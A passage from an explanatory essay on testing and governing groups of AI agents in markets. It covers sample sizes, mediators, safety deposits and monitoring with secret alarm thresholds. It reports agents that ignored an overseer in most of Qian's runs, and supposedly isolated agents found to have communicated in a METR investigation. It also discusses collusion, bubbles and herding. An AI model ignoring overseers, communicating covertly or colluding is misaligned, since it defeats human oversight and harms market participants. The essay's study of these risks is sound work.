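Testing three levels of each of the first four gives 81 settings, or 4,050 runs at 50 runs per setting. Qian's whole project made about 43,000 calls to the model and cost $138.76. At that price per call, 4,050 runs with 20 agents and 18 rounds would cost about $4,700. A realistic market would cost more because it would need longer prompts and more agents, but the expense doesn't justify running each setting only once.

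If a set-up fails one time in eight, eight runs still have a 34% chance of showing no failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one run in 20, a tester needs 59 runs. Too few runs can also make a useless remedy look effective. Suppose a market forms bubbles half the time and a new rule has no effect. A regulator who runs the market once without the rule and once with it has a one-in-four chance of seeing a bubble only in the first run.

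Averages can also mislead. The 10.6 in the middle of Qian's table is the average of seven groups that ignored the overseer and one that complied. Testers should report how many runs ended in each way, along with the worst result.

They should also measure outcomes for the whole group: how far prices are from fundamental value or cost, how similarly agents trade, how deep the worst falls are, and who loses money. Asking users whether they are happy isn't enough, because in Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker agent got worse prices without noticing. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with the weaker agent rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for people with the stronger one. Of 28 people represented by both agents in separate runs, 11 preferred the run with the weaker one.

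A company can easily test copies of its own agent together, but in a real market they will meet other companies' agents. Hammond and colleagues warn that commercial secrecy could prevent joint tests and suggest that governments help to arrange them. Testers also need to check that agents meant to be separate really are. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for the evaluator METR, found that OpenAI agents assumed to be isolated had communicated.

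### Building safety into the market

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a network of specialised agents. A group of agents could, for example, produce a financial report that none could produce alone, with one finding a company's filings, another extracting the figures, a third analysing them and a coordinator writing up the result. Testing each agent separately for dangerous abilities would miss those that only the network has.

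Single models have become much more capable since the paper came out, so such a network may be a less likely route to general intelligence than it seemed. Its advice on market design doesn't depend on that forecast. Tomašev and colleagues ask designers to combine market rules, minimum standards for every agent, monitoring of the whole network and outside regulation. Their proposals include:

- Agents put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work and lose it if an independent overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently.
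- Agents pay for the trouble they cause others. An agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates, for example, would pay a higher fee because it makes everyone's searches worse.
- Agents register a role, and the market's software blocks any action outside it.
- Safe agents earn certificates that let them charge more, since safety checks could otherwise make them too slow and expensive to compete.
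- Monitors keep some alarm thresholds secret and change them, because an agent that knows a limit can stay just below it.

Secret thresholds would also make it harder for traders to anticipate a trading halt and rush to sell before it, although honest firms would find it harder to plan.

Layers of defence help most when they fail independently. If each of four layers misses one harmful episode in ten, and their failures are independent, one in 10,000 gets past all four. But if the agents, the overseer and the monitors all run on one model and share a blind spot, as many as one in ten could get through.

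### What could a mediator do?

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, propose mediators, third parties that influence which agents people deploy and how those agents interact. In their example, two companies use agents to negotiate a contract. Each company picks an expensive or a cheap model, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices to improve its bargaining position. If each does what is best for itself, both pick the cheap model, the second company adds the tool, and each earns 3.90. Both would have earned more with expensive models and no tool (3.91 and 4.23).

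A mediator could ban the tool. Both companies would still pick the cheap model, but their combined earnings would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. The first company would gain 0.72 and the second would lose 0.05, so the mediator might have to arrange compensation.

A promise of payment can coordinate agents without a ban. Suppose two companies' agents each choose a format for communicating with the other. The first company prefers ordinary language and the second prefers structured data. If the formats match, the company that prefers the chosen one earns 5 and the other earns 3. If they don't, each loses 2. A mediator promises to pay the first company 6 if it uses ordinary language and the second doesn't. Ordinary language is then the first company's best choice whatever the second does, so the second uses it too, and the mediator never has to pay.

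To be fairer, the mediator could toss a coin and tell both companies which format to use. Each would average 4, and neither could gain by ignoring the advice. A mediator could also give agents slightly different information to keep their choices varied. This might help with crowded chargers and roads, since language models are poor at randomising.

The payoffs in these examples are invented, and a real mediator would have to estimate them. It would also need some power over the participants, which a trading platform has but an open network may not. The choice of goal matters even more. Madmon and Tennenholtz measure welfare by adding up the players' payoffs. If the players are shops and the total leaves out their customers, a mediator that maximises it will organise a cartel. They accept that the calculation may need to include people outside the interaction.

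### Would safe agents and ordinary law be enough?

Drivers are tested individually, and traffic law handles most of what those tests miss. A law about which way to pull over would have solved the ambulance problem. Similarly, it might be enough to build agents that serve their owners honestly and apply existing laws on fraud, cartels and negligence to the people who deploy them. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge a related objection, that markets often correct themselves and clumsy intervention can discourage innovation. They reply that researchers should work out when mediation is needed instead of assuming that it always is.

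Some evidence supports this view. Every firm running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived in the basic Agent Bazaar market, and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected collusion whenever it considered it. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which new generations of agents could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined. These were 2024 models, but the result suggests that a good disposition can survive some selection. Qian's groups also complied completely when the bonus for complying was large enough.

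The law can already hold a company responsible as a single entity, and when several parties cause a harm together, it can sometimes make any one of them pay the full compensation. Tomašev and colleagues add that a network of agents may be easier to govern than one very capable system, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than a model's internal reasoning.

However, an agent that serves its owner faithfully will still compete with agents that serve other owners. If a thousand funds each sell a falling share for a good reason, they may cause a crash without any of them being liable, because liability often depends on somebody having failed to take reasonable care. Compensation also comes only after the crash. Lawmakers could set duties in advance, such as requiring funds to vary their rules for automatic sales, but they would need population tests to find out which duties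 help.

Better agents might take the group into account. Hammond and colleagues discuss the idea that an agent facing near-copies of itself should expect them to choose as it does. A fund's agent might then sell slowly because it realises that a thousand others are about to make the same decision. Designing each agent well could then solve part of the group problem, but this may be hard. Mori and Johnson's contrarian agents tried to avoid the crowd but still usually overloaded the shared resource.

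Several findings would support relying on individual safety and ordinary law:

- Agents' individual test results predict how groups of them behave, even when the mix of models and the amount of scarcity change.
- Better-aligned versions of a model produce fewer bubbles and less herding, even when every agent runs on the same version.
- After real incidents, investigators can usually trace the harm to an agent that broke a rule or would have failed an individual test.

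The individual approach already looks promising against price-fixing, because an agent can refuse to join a cartel, but it looks weaker against bubbles. The advisers in Saxena and colleagues' market were paid to forecast the price accurately, and they drove prices to many times fundamental value while doing so.
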